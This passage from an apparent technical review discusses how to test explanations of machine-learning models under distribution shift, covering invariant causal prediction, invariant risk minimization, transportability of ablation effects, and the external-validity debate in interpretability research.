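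A fidelity test rejects the x1 explanation in (b), and could do so before the shift, when the explanation is already wrong in 14 percent of cases. Invariant causal prediction can't use those errors directly, because it has to allow for random noise in Y. But the fidelity test rejects only a single rule, while the failure of {1} counts against every explanation that uses x1 alone, whatever its threshold or formula.

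Since the model has no noise, the researcher can replace invariance with a stricter requirement. If S contains every input the model uses, any two cases that agree on S must get the same output. A single pair that agrees on S but gets different outputs proves that S is incomplete. Such pairs rarely occur by chance when the inputs are continuous, but the researcher can create them by holding S fixed and editing the rest. The true set can never fail this check, so it needs no significance level. In (b), the empty set and {1} both fail, and the intersection of the sets that pass is {2}. The check would give the same answer in the first environment alone.

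Whether we can tell which inputs a noiseless model uses therefore depends on which combinations of input values occur in the pooled data, and dividing that data into environments adds no information. In (a), every case lies on the line x1 = x2, so even the stricter check can't separate the two.

The stricter check also works for the earlier model in which x3 switches between x1 and x2. If x3 is always positive in one environment and always negative in the other, every set that contains x3 passes the invariance test because the environments share no values of x3. Under the stricter check, only {1, 2, 3} passes if x1 and x2 are independent.

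### Learning invariant features by optimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of candidate variables. For images the obvious candidates are pixels, but no fixed set of pixels causes an image to show a cow. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to learn the right variables from the data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that must tell cows from camels. If most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the network can do well by using the background. Training on photographs from several countries, with different mixes of backgrounds, is meant to push the network toward using the animal's shape.

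The method learns two things together, a function Φ that turns an input into features and a classifier β that makes a prediction from those features. Write R_e(Φ, β) for their average loss in environment e. The objective is to

minimize the average of R_e(Φ, β) over the environments, subject to β minimizing R_e(Φ, ·) in every environment e.

The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for these features everywhere. Background features should violate it, because the best weight on "grass" differs between countries. The constrained problem is hard to solve, so in practice researchers minimize the average of

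R_e(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖².

The second term is the squared slope of the loss as β changes. It is zero when no small change to β would reduce the loss in that environment, and λ sets the term's weight.

One could use the same objective to select an explanation of a model by treating the model's outputs as the labels. The objective's failures are therefore relevant to anyone looking for an explanation that works across environments.

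In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyze data with some features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment and d_e "environmental" features whose relation to it varies. They prove that, when everything is linear, invariant risk minimization finds the right solution if there are more than d_e environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e or fewer, some solution that uses environmental features satisfies the method's constraint and has a lower loss than the right one.

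For example, suppose feature A averages 2 for one class and −2 for the other in the first environment, and is pure noise in the second. Feature B is pure noise in the first environment and averages 2 and −2 in the second. The best weight on either feature changes between environments, but the best weight on A + B doesn't, because the sum averages 2 and −2 in both, with the same spread. A third environment where both features average −1 and 1 would show that the sum's relation to the label isn't invariant, because it reverses there. If both features averaged 1 and −1 instead, the sum would still average 2 and −2, and the third environment wouldn't reveal the problem.

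In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features within a region around each training environment, and all the features elsewhere. These regions contain nearly all of the training data, and the share outside them shrinks exponentially with d_e, the number of environmental features. In one case covered by their formula, with 320 environmental features, that share is at most about 1 in 22,000, which is too small to affect the penalty much. In a new environment far enough from the old ones, almost every input falls outside the regions, and the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, it is wrong more than 97 percent of the time.

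Kamath and colleagues point out that this construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the predictor can in effect memorize them, and they give a counterexample that doesn't need this. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Input X1 differs from Y 10 percent of the time in every environment. Input X2 differs from Y 20 percent of the time in one training environment, 25 percent in the other, and 90 percent in the test environment. The table gives the test loss, which is half the average squared error.

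| Method | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimization with the exact constraint | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.28 |
| Invariant risk minimization in its practical form | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 |

The practical form relies more on the misleading input than ordinary training does. It replaces the exact constraint with the weaker requirement that multiplying the prediction φ by a constant must not reduce the loss in any environment. For squared error, this means that the average of φ² must equal the average of φ·Y. Both averages are linear in X2's error rate, so if they are equal at two error rates, they are equal at all of them. The bad predictor therefore satisfies the weaker constraint in every environment of this family, including the one where it does worst. It also has the lowest training loss of the predictors that satisfy the constraint, and this remains true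 however many environments the researcher adds with X2 error rates below 28 percent.

This failure comes from checking an average, when the relation at each input value should stay the same. A test of explanations could fail the same way, for example if it checked only whether an explanation predicts the right share of positive outputs in each environment.

The results with real networks are less dramatic. On colored images of handwritten digits, Kamath and colleagues found that the practical method clearly beat ordinary training in the original benchmark and roughly tied with it in their harder version. The method is also sensitive to scale. *A Call for Better Unit Testing for Invariant Risk Minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) reports that it beat ordinary training on a standard synthetic task but did worse than ordinary training when the true weights were smaller.

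### How many environments are enough

Published answers to how many environments are needed range from two to infinitely many, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how the environments differ. Peters and colleagues prove that two can be enough for a linear system with normally distributed noise, if the second environment randomly disturbs all the candidate variables at once. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that three are enough to find the direction of causal relations in certain nonlinear systems. This is harder in practice. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) reports experiments in which an algorithm with three environments did about 25 to 30 percent better than chance on systems of five variables, but no better than chance on systems of ten.

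*Beyond identifiability* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, about log d environments are enough to recover d hidden causes if each environment can act on several causes at once. So few are enough because each cause can have its own combination of environments that disturb it. Ten environments allow 1,024 combinations, enough for 1,000 causes.

If each environment only moves the averages of the spurious features, the number of environments needed is much larger. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, require the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction. With n environments there are at most n − 1 independent differences, so covering 50 directions takes at least 51 environments. This agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold.

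The required number of environments is only a minimum, because similar environments add little. Zhou and colleagues measure diversity by γ, the largest gap between environments in the average of any spurious feature. If γ is 0, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In the case they analyze most fully, the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples that number.

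Kamath and colleagues show that no number of environments is enough without an assumption about how the unseen ones relate to the seen ones. Even if environments vary continuously with a setting such as the year, the pattern can change direction beyond the observed range, and observing infinitely many environments within that range won't reveal the change. If the probabilities are an analytic function of the setting, which means that the function's values over any short interval determine it everywhere, two environments are almost always enough for the exact method when there are finitely many possible inputs and outputs.

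Finding the answer can be slow even when the data contain it. Thirty candidate variables, for example, give more than a billion sets to test. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any useful invariant solution exists is NP-hard, even with two environments and linear relations, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Newer methods try to avoid checking each set separately. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) describes one such method, Bayesian invariant prediction, which gives each variable a hidden on-or-off indicator and estimates which indicators are on.

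### Choosing shifts for an explanation

Much of this difficulty comes from having to use whatever environments are available, but someone testing an explanation of a model can often create new ones. If the explanation names x1 and the tester suspects the model uses x2 instead, a useful shift changes x2 relative to x1. Data from a new hospital may not do this, as in the drug-dose example. Before collecting more data, the tester can check whether the inputs named by the explanation already vary separately from their likely rivals.

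When there are many rival explanations, the tester can draw all the inputs independently, which removes every correlation among them at once. This resembles the random disturbance of all variables that lets Peters and colleagues use only two environments. A tester who worries about 50 spurious features may therefore need only one well-designed environment, whereas 50 natural ones would be too few. Drawing inputs independently is easy with the columns of a loan application but much harder with concepts, since rewriting a review to change its sentiment may also change its length and vocabulary.

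The new inputs don't have to overlap with the old ones. Patel notes that in the statistical version of the method, large differences between environments make invariance more informative but the tests less reliable. A fidelity test avoids this problem because it compares the explanation with the model on each input. The tester can therefore use inputs as far from the original data as the explanation's scope allows.

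Tests on independent inputs can still miss an error that occurs only in a small region, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction. Suppose an explanation fails only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds in 1 percent of cases. The explanation and the model will then disagree on one input in a million. Random testing would need about three million inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding the error, but a tester who suspects those three conditions can find it with a single input that meets all of them.

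## Transportability: when an explanation's numbers should change

Invariant causal prediction looks for relationships that stay the same across environments. But much of the evidence for a mechanism is averages, such as the drop in accuracy when a researcher removes a component, and these can change with the inputs even when the mechanism doesn't. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a theory of how such numbers should change. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can compute it for a new setting from experiments in the old one, observations of both, and assumptions about where the two differ.

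### Two cities and a diagram

Their main example is a medical trial in Los Angeles. Researchers assign a treatment X at random and record an outcome Y for each age group Z. They want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average and the researchers can observe people but can't run a trial. P stands for probabilities in Los Angeles and P\* for those in New York. The notation do(x) means that someone sets X to x, as in a trial, instead of observing people who already have that value.

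A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, age and treatment both have arrows to the outcome, and age has an arrow to treatment because older people seek treatment more often outside the trial. A selection diagram adds nodes labeled S, which point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the two populations. Here, S points only to age. The missing arrow from S to the outcome represents the assumption that people of the same age respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities.

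The age-specific results carry over to New York if the diagram meets a separation condition. After we delete every arrow into X, because the trial sets X at random, Z and X together must block every path from S to Y. The only path here runs from S through age to Y, and comparing people of the same age blocks it. The effect in New York then follows in three steps:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | do(x))

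P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P\*(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The first line averages over age groups. The second holds because treatment doesn't change anyone's age. The third uses the separation condition to replace New York's age-specific results, which nobody has measured, with those from Los Angeles. The researchers take the trial's result for each age group and weight it by that group's share of New York's population.

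The same formula can give a wrong answer if Z only stands in for the variable that matters. Suppose the researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill depends on age but doesn't affect the treatment or the outcome. If both cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged to New York, and weighting by skill would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs an adjustment. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that both cases can produce the same recorded data, so the researchers have to know why skill differs.

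### When no formula exists

*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a small example in which transport is impossible. X equals a hidden coin flip U unless an experimenter intervenes on X. U also affects Y, and S points to Y. In the first city, Y is 1 when X and U differ. In the second city, either Y is 1 when X and U agree, or Y is always 1.

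Observing the second city can't distinguish the two possibilities, because X and U agree for everyone there, which makes Y equal to 1 under both. The experiment in the first city can't distinguish them either, since Y is determined differently there. But if someone set X to 1 in the second city, Y would be 1 half the time under the first possibility and all the time under the second. The available data fit both answers, so no formula can determine from them which is correct.

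Bareinboim and Pearl also prove that their algorithm is complete. For any selection diagram, it returns a correct formula if one exists, and otherwise it returns the part of the diagram that makes transport impossible. They prove that the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x), is complete too, meaning that its rules are enough to derive a formula whenever one exists. These results assume nothing about the form of the equations, so an effect that cannot be transported from the diagram alone may become transportable once researchers know more about how the causes combine. The results also take the diagram as given, so the formula can be wrong if the diagram is wrong.

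### Predicting the effect of an ablation

For a network, X can be whether the researcher ablates a component, Y whether the model answers correctly, and Z the type of prompt. Suppose that ablation costs 40 percentage points of accuracy on type A and 5 points on type B. The source data, on which the researcher built the explanation, are 80 percent type A and 20 percent type B. The target data have the opposite mix. Applying the transport formula with and without the ablation, and subtracting, gives

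average drop = Σz (drop on type z) × (share of type z).

- Source: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5 = 33 points.
- Target: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12 points.

The average effect falls by almost two-thirds even though the component does exactly what it did before. A tester who required a constant average effect would therefore reject a true explanation. A drop of 33 points on the target data would be suspicious, because it would mean that the ablation's effect on at least one type had changed. The average of the two results, 22.5, would describe neither set of prompts. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, makes the same complaint about standard ways of pooling medical studies, which he describes as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

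A better test is to predict the change and then check it. The researcher measures the drop on each type in the source data, counts the types in the target data, and writes down the prediction of 12 points before running the ablation there. In medicine, the formula replaces a trial that nobody can run, but a researcher studying a network can usually run the experiment in the new setting and see whether the prediction was wrong.

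The prediction needs a margin of error. With 1,000 prompts in each set, and assuming that ablation never corrects a wrong answer, sampling error alone could put the measured drop about 3 points above or below the predicted one. A drop between 9 and 15 points would be consistent with the prediction, but a 20-point drop would not. More than half of this uncertainty comes from the source data's 200 type B prompts, because type B is rare there but makes up most of the target. Testing more type B prompts from the source would narrow the range with little extra work.

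The researcher should also compare the drops type by type. If ablation caused a drop of 20 points on type A and 10 on type B in the target data, the average would still be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12, even though both effects had changed.

If both drops match, the result supports the claim that the prompt's type accounts for the differences in the ablation's effect. It is weaker evidence about what the component does, because any explanation that sorts the prompts the same way gives the same prediction when combined with the measured values of 40 and 5. The test is more demanding when the explanation itself implies the size of an effect. For example, if the component only copies names, ablating it should cause no drop on prompts where the answer isn't a name.

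### What the researcher has to know

Part of the diagram is easier to draw for a network than for a city, because the network's weights are fixed and so no selection node points to any step of its computation. But the output depends on the whole prompt, and "type A" is only a summary of it. The separation condition therefore requires the ablation's average effect on prompts of the same type to be the same in source and target, even if those prompts differ in other ways. The condition fails if, for example, type A prompts are longer in the target data and the component matters more in long prompts.

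The prediction of 12 points also assumes that the ablation is the same in both settings. If the ablation substitutes average activity, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), recomputing that average on the target prompts changes the intervention as well as the data.

A proxy for the prompt's type can cause the same trouble as language skill did. Suppose the researcher sorts prompts by length. In the source data, 80 percent of prompts are short, and type A makes up 90 percent of the short prompts and 40 percent of the long ones. The average drop is 36.5 points on short prompts and 19 on long ones. In the target data, 40 percent of prompts are short, and type A makes up 20 percent of each group. Weighting the source results by length predicts a drop of 0.4 × 36.5 + 0.6 × 19 = 26 points, but the true drop is 12. The researcher might conclude that the mechanism had changed, when the error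 came only from sorting prompts by length instead of type.

If the researcher doesn't know the relevant types at all, the average drop can't refute the explanation. The ablation changes the answer on some source prompts and not on others, so a different mix of the same prompts could produce any drop from 0 to 100 points. Choosing the types after seeing the target result doesn't solve this, because some way of sorting the prompts will nearly always account for the change.

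With networks, researchers can find the types using a method that medicine lacks. They can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and record the effect on that prompt, whereas a patient can't both take and not take a drug. They can then look for properties that predict large effects in one half of the source data, check them on the other half, and settle the list before looking at the target data.

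Sometimes the relevant property is easy to find. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablates ten sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, a small language model, on indirect object identification, the name-completion task. Each feature is most active for a particular name. When that name was the right answer, removing the feature reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names by 0.67 on average. Removing it had essentially no effect on other prompts. The average effect of removing such a feature therefore depends on how often its name is the answer.

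Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, found in simulations that including every property that differs between two datasets makes estimates noisier if some of those properties don't affect the outcome. Including causes of the outcome made the estimates more precise, even when those causes had the same distribution in both populations. When an ablation has several candidate properties, this suggests starting with those that affect the model's answers rather than with the most visible differences between the datasets.

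Reweighting is not enough when the target contains types that never occur in the source. Mehrotra and colleagues rule this out by requiring transport-positivity, which means that every relevant type in the target must have some chance of appearing in the source, both with and without the treatment. Suppose the target is 20 percent type A, 50 percent type B and 30 percent a new type C. Types A and B contribute 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 points to the average drop. If ablation could cause a drop of 0 to 100 points on type C, the average drop could be anywhere from 10.5 to 40.5 points, and few results would contradict the prediction.

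The researcher needs an assumption about type C to narrow that range. In Mehrotra and colleagues' simulations, estimates stayed unbiased even where the source and target data barely overlapped, but only because the fitted equations had the correct form. An explanation can supply the assumption. If it implies that the component does nothing on type C, the prediction is 10.5 points, and a result of 25 would count against the explanation. Predicting the effect with a new type included is riskier than reweighting the old types, but it also tests the explanation's claim about the component, which reweighting barely does.

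### Which differences matter depends on the measure

A selection diagram can require more information than a prediction needs. Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*, distinguish two assumptions about people with the same measured characteristics. One is that a particular measure of the effect, such as the risk difference, is the same in both populations. The other is that the whole distribution of outcomes, with and without treatment, is the same. Selection diagrams rely on the second assumption, so researchers who use them must account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations. Under the first assumption, researchers need to account only for what changes the size of the effect on the chosen scale.

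Huitfeldt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trial in which homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Suppose another country has different rates of heart disease for unknown reasons. Because those causes are unmeasured, the second assumption permits no prediction for that country, although most people would expect homeopathy to have no effect there either. The same problem arises if a researcher finds that ablating a component has no effect and then moves to prompts that are harder for unknown reasons.

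Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, reply that the diagram needs more detail. They borrow an example from Huitfeldt in which Los Angeles runs a trial of Russian roulette. During the trial, 17.5 percent of players die, compared with 1 percent of non-players. In New York, where nobody plays, 5 percent die over the same period. What percentage would die there if everyone had to play?

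| Assumption | Predicted deaths in New York |
|---|---|
| The game adds the same number of percentage points | 21.5 percent |
| The game multiplies the risk of death by the same factor | 87.5 percent |
| The game multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor | 20.8 percent |

In a simple diagram, S points to death because the cities' death rates differ even without the game, so the effect can't be transported. Cinelli and Pearl split the causes of death into poor health, which differs between the cities, and bad luck with the revolver, which doesn't. They also assume that these causes are independent and that either is enough to kill. The game then kills one-sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived, so the death rate with the game in New York is 5 + 95/6, or 20.8 percent.

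The reply answers the charge that selection diagrams can't handle such cases, but it concedes part of the objection. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2019), a blog on causal inference, acknowledges that the prediction depends on constraints on the outcome equation, which an ordinary selection diagram doesn't include. Both sides therefore need an assumption about how the causes combine. I think Cinelli and Pearl's approach is more useful for testing explanations because it requires the researcher to state that assumption.

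Data from a second city can also test the assumption that the game works the same way in both cities. Suppose Chicago runs the same trial, and 25 percent of the players die. If 10 percent of the non-players die, the two cities' results together imply that the game kills one-sixth of those who would otherwise have survived and saves nobody. If only 5 percent of the non-players die, the equations give a probability of −1.03 that the game saves someone who would otherwise have died. That is impossible, so the assumption must be false.

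Cinelli and Pearl apply the method to real trials of vitamin A supplements for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, the supplements raised survival by about 0.3 percentage points, from 98.9 to 99.2 percent. In West Java, survival without them was lower, at 95.4 percent. Assuming that the supplements never cause a death, the method predicts that survival there would rise to 96.7 percent with them (95 percent interval, 95.6 to 97.5). The actual figure was 96.8 percent, so the effect was more than four times as large as in Aceh, as the method predicted. However, the interval is wide, and both trials had ended long before Cinelli and Pearl made the calculation. They also warn that the assumption fails if many children die of causes that vitamin A can't prevent.

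Researchers disagree about which measure is usually the most stable. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) favors the risk difference, because it requires adjustment only for shifted variables that change the treatment's effect. When hidden factors determine whether the treatment affects each person, *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) favors the ratio of survival rates if the treatment is harmful and the ratio of risks if it is protective.

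For a network, the explanation should determine which measure of an effect we expect to stay constant. Suppose it implies that ablation makes half of the model's correct answers wrong, regardless of prompt difficulty. If accuracy falls from 80 to 40 percent on the source data, it should fall from 50 to 25 percent on harder prompts. The drop shrinks from 40 percentage points to 25, but the ratio of accuracy after ablation to accuracy before it stays at one half.

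If the explanation is instead that a component adds a fixed amount to the right answer's score, its effect on the gap in scores should stay constant. In *From Correlation to Cause*, removing 15 features together reduced the average gap from 3.71 to 3.33, but accuracy fell only from 100 to 98.4 percent because most of the gaps were large enough to stay positive. On harder prompts with gaps of 0.2 or 0.3, the same reduction would reverse many answers, so accuracy would fall much further even though the features contributed just as much.

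### Work on model internals

Little published work applies this theory to the inside of trained networks, although Joshi and colleagues recommend it to interpretability researchers. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) connects transportability to the theory of high-level causal descriptions that underlies interchange interventions, but it assumes that the researcher already knows which mechanisms differ. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) relaxes that assumption by treating the list of differing mechanisms as a guess to revise. It calls a quantity "circuit-transportable" if the source data, two causal diagrams and that list determine it uniquely. The method could help researchers who don't know which prompt types matter, but the definition concerns causal models of the data, not explanations of a network. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability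 Research* (2025) instead addresses when a claim about one model's mechanism also holds for other models.

Experiments are also scarce. Makou and colleagues write that, before their study, researchers had hardly examined whether the circuits for a task change when only the input distribution does. No published study seems to predict how an ablation's average effect will change under a shift and then check the prediction. The experiment would not be difficult. If the figure of 0.67 for the name features is right, removing one feature should reduce the average gap by about 0.07 when its name is the answer to 10 percent of the prompts, and by about 0.34 when it is the answer to half of them.

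## The external-validity debate: must a true explanation travel?

The transport formula predicts how an effect should change between two settings when researchers know how the settings differ. Often they don't, but they still have to decide how much a failure in the new setting should count against the original finding. Social scientists and philosophers have debated this for decades, and interpretability researchers have begun a similar debate.

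### True in the experiment, true elsewhere

Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963) examines 16 experimental designs for 12 common threats to valid inference. Eight threaten internal validity, which is whether the treatment caused the measured difference in the experiment. For example, pupils may do better at the end of a year because they are older rather than because of a new teaching method. The other four threaten external validity, which is the extent to which the effect holds for other people, settings and versions of the treatment. A test before the new lessons, for example, may alert pupils to the material, and the lessons may then help them more than they would help pupils who took no test.

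Suppose a second school skips the test and finds no benefit. If the lessons did help at the first school, this result is evidence only against a broader claim about pupils in general. But if the first school's pupils improved only because they were older, the original conclusion was false, and a careful trial at the second school would also find no benefit. We can't tell which of these happened from the second school's result alone, so we have to recheck the evidence from the first.

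Zeroing a component can disrupt the rest of the network, which threatens an ablation's internal validity, and using prompts from a single template threatens its external validity. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) add that validity is a property of inferences rather than experiments, since one experiment can support some inferences and not others. An ablation on 500 prompts from one template may be good evidence that a component matters on those prompts but poor evidence that it matters whenever the model completes a name. If the component turns out not to matter on a new template, that refutes only the broader claim.

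Some experimenters don't intend to generalize. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that critics often fault a study for lacking external validity when its purpose was to show what can happen, or to check what a theory implies should happen in the laboratory. One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, who could cling to a wire "mother" that gave milk or a cloth one that didn't. The theory that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them implied that the monkeys would prefer the wire mother, but they preferred the cloth one. This result contradicted the theory's prediction, even though wild monkeys never face this choice.

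Makou and colleagues provide the same kind of evidence. They trained small transformers to switch between two rules, which shows that a network can learn to switch, whether or not any commercial model does.

On Mook's view, failures count against an explanation only if they occur within its scope, but the inputs can be artificial. If someone claims that a component copies any name that appears only once, made-up names are a fair test, even if no user will ever type them. Explanations of deployed models usually need a wide scope, because people want them to predict what the model will do next.

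Laboratory findings also differ in how well they hold up in the field. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Gregory Mitchell concludes that external validity has to be judged "finding by finding, setting by setting". Laboratory studies of gender differences held up especially poorly under more realistic conditions.

### Causes that need support

A television left on can burn a house down, but only if something else is also present, such as faulty wiring. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, call such conditions support factors. They write the effect of a treatment on person i as θ(w_i), where w_i lists that person's support factors. Two populations have the same average effect if and only if θ(w_i) has the same average in both, but support factors tend to vary from place to place.

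For example, paying poor families to send their children to school works only if a school is within reach and the parents don't object to it. Deaton and Cartwright cite 29 estimates of how such payments affect attendance. The estimates range from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and all but four are positive.

Deaton and Cartwright think it is usually unhelpful to ask simply whether a result holds elsewhere. A failed replication doesn't make the original result useless, and researchers often learn a lot by finding out why it failed. Deaton and Cartwright are just as skeptical of repeated success. Their example is Bertrand Russell's chicken, who inferred from many mornings' experience that the farmer came to feed her. On Christmas morning he wrung her neck. More mornings of being fed wouldn't have helped her predict this, because she didn't understand why he was feeding her.

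Components of a network can have support factors too. Suppose an attention head copies a name into the answer, but only after an earlier head has marked that name. Ablating the copying head lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on common names, which the earlier head marks. The same ablation has no effect on rare names, because the earlier head doesn't mark them. This refutes the claim that the model always relies on the copying head to complete names, but not the claim that the head copies marked names.

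Someone could excuse any failure of an explanation by blaming a missing condition, but in a network, researchers can often test the excuse. Here they could use an interchange intervention to supply the missing mark in a run with a rare name. If the head then copies the name, the excuse was right; if it doesn't, the failure counts against the explanation.

How much a failure should lower our confidence depends on how often faithful explanations fail the same test. Suppose a researcher is 70 percent confident that an explanation is faithful, and expects a spurious one to fail a particular shift test 80 percent of the time. If missing support factors would make a faithful explanation fail 30 percent of the time, then after a failure the researcher's confidence should be

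(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.47.

Now suppose the researcher chooses new inputs that keep the known support factors in place, so that a faithful explanation would fail only 5 percent of the time. If the explanation fails on these inputs, confidence that it is faithful should drop to about 13 percent.

### Invariance as a matter of degree

James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanatory relationship has to hold under some interventions on the variables it mentions, but not all of them. For example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it, until they stretch it too far. Woodward argues that this relationship can still explain the spring's behavior. One relationship is more invariant than another if it holds under all the same changes and some further ones.

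This helps distinguish two earlier examples in which an explanation names x1 and its fidelity falls from 1 to 0.5. In one, the model switches from x1 to x2 when x3 is negative, which never happens in the old data. In the other, the model uses only x2, which always equals x1 in the old data. Suppose a tester takes an old input with x1 = 1 and changes only x1, to −1. The switching model's output changes from 1 to 0, as the explanation predicts, while the other model's output stays at 1.

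The explanation of the switching model is therefore invariant over a limited range, like the law of the spring. The other explanation fails when someone moves x1 alone across the threshold. The tester found this difference by editing familiar inputs, and the distant shift that lowered both fidelities to 0.5 couldn't have revealed it.

If invariance comes in degrees, a failure under one shift marks a limit on where the explanation holds. The failure is strong evidence that the explanation is false only if the dependence it describes should have survived that shift. However, an explanation that holds only for prompts of exactly 12 words may be true and still be of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy the model.

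### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test a chemical on rats to learn what it does to people. To rely on the results, they need to know that the relevant mechanism is similar in both species. But if they knew enough about the human mechanism to say that, they might not need the rats. Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

Steel's solution is to compare only parts of the mechanism. Researchers first work out the steps in the animal, then check the steps where animals and people are most likely to differ. If the earlier steps affect the outcome only through a later one, comparing that later step can also reveal differences that arose earlier. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. By comparing how rats, mice and people process the poison, researchers could judge that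 rats were the better guide to people without tracing the whole path to cancer in humans. The result in mice was evidence that the species differ at some step, not that the account of rats was false.

Much of this difficulty disappears with AI models because researchers can experiment on the target directly. For example, a bank can check whether an explanation of its credit model holds for applicants from a new region by running the model on their applications and, if it has access to the weights, repeating the ablations and interchange interventions.

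The same circularity arises for untested inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber any test set. To argue that the model handles untested prompts the same way as tested ones, a researcher needs some reason to think that the two are alike in the ways that affect the model's processing. That requires knowing something about how the model would process the untested prompts.

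Steel's shortcut may help here. If an explanation implies that everything relevant passes through one internal value, the developer can record that value on each incoming prompt and flag prompts where it falls outside the tested range, without further interventions. But this check can miss a prompt on which the model computes its output another way, since the recorded value may fall within the tested range even though the output no longer depends on it.

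### Saying in advance what would count as failure

The dispute among interpretability researchers is partly about what a paper should have to state. Joshi and colleagues want papers to specify, for each claim, the exact causal quantity it concerns, the interventions that would measure that quantity, and the rival explanations that the evidence doesn't rule out. They sort claims using Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals.

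Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association:** some activations predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that a reader of the activations can detect refusal, but not that the model uses them to refuse.
- **Intervention:** replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the effect extends to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.
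- **Counterfactual:** on one particular prompt that got past the model, a specific change to the activations would have made it refuse.

A failure on a new jailbreak is a serious problem for a researcher's claim to have found the refusal mechanism, but it does not contradict a claim of an effect on only the tested prompts.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without further assumptions. This seems too pessimistic for a claim about activations on a single prompt, because a researcher can rerun the network on that prompt with different activations. Claims about concepts such as honesty are harder to verify, because the researcher has to show that changing the activations changed honesty and nothing else.

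A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 44 to 63 percent) used language that could imply a higher rung of the ladder than the method supported. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere. Papers on circuit discovery averaged 64 percent, and applied papers averaged 35 percent.

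The main figure of 53.5 percent is uncertain because language models did the annotation. When seven models classified the same claims with the same instructions, their rates ranged from 34 to 66 percent. Claude Opus 4.5, which helped produce the main figure, gave only 41.9 percent in this test. Agreement on how strong each claim was reached 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. They checked only 43 of the claims against the original papers. When they stopped counting claims that relied on conventional wording such as "the circuit", the rate fell to 47 percent.

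The definitions are also inconsistent. In the instructions to the annotators, "encodes" counts as a counterfactual claim, but in the checklist for authors at the end of the paper, "X encodes Y" counts as an association. One kind of interchange intervention is on the second rung in the instructions, while interchange interventions are on the third in the checklist. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the findings are unreliable. The pilot supports the weaker conclusion that readers can often take a claim more broadly than its evidence allows. Such readers may then treat an ordinary limit on a result as a refutation of it.

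The main opposition is a pragmatic view that Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025). It holds that researchers should choose test tasks where success would help with their ultimate goal, and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks, without having to settle whether they have found the model's real concepts. Prediction can be a goal in itself, and in that case instability matters because the tool has stopped working, whatever it implies about the mechanism.

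Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if whatever produced it also matters beyond that task. They cite probes, simple classifiers that read sparse autoencoder features, which failed under distribution shift. In their view, the training data hadn't determined which features should generalize.

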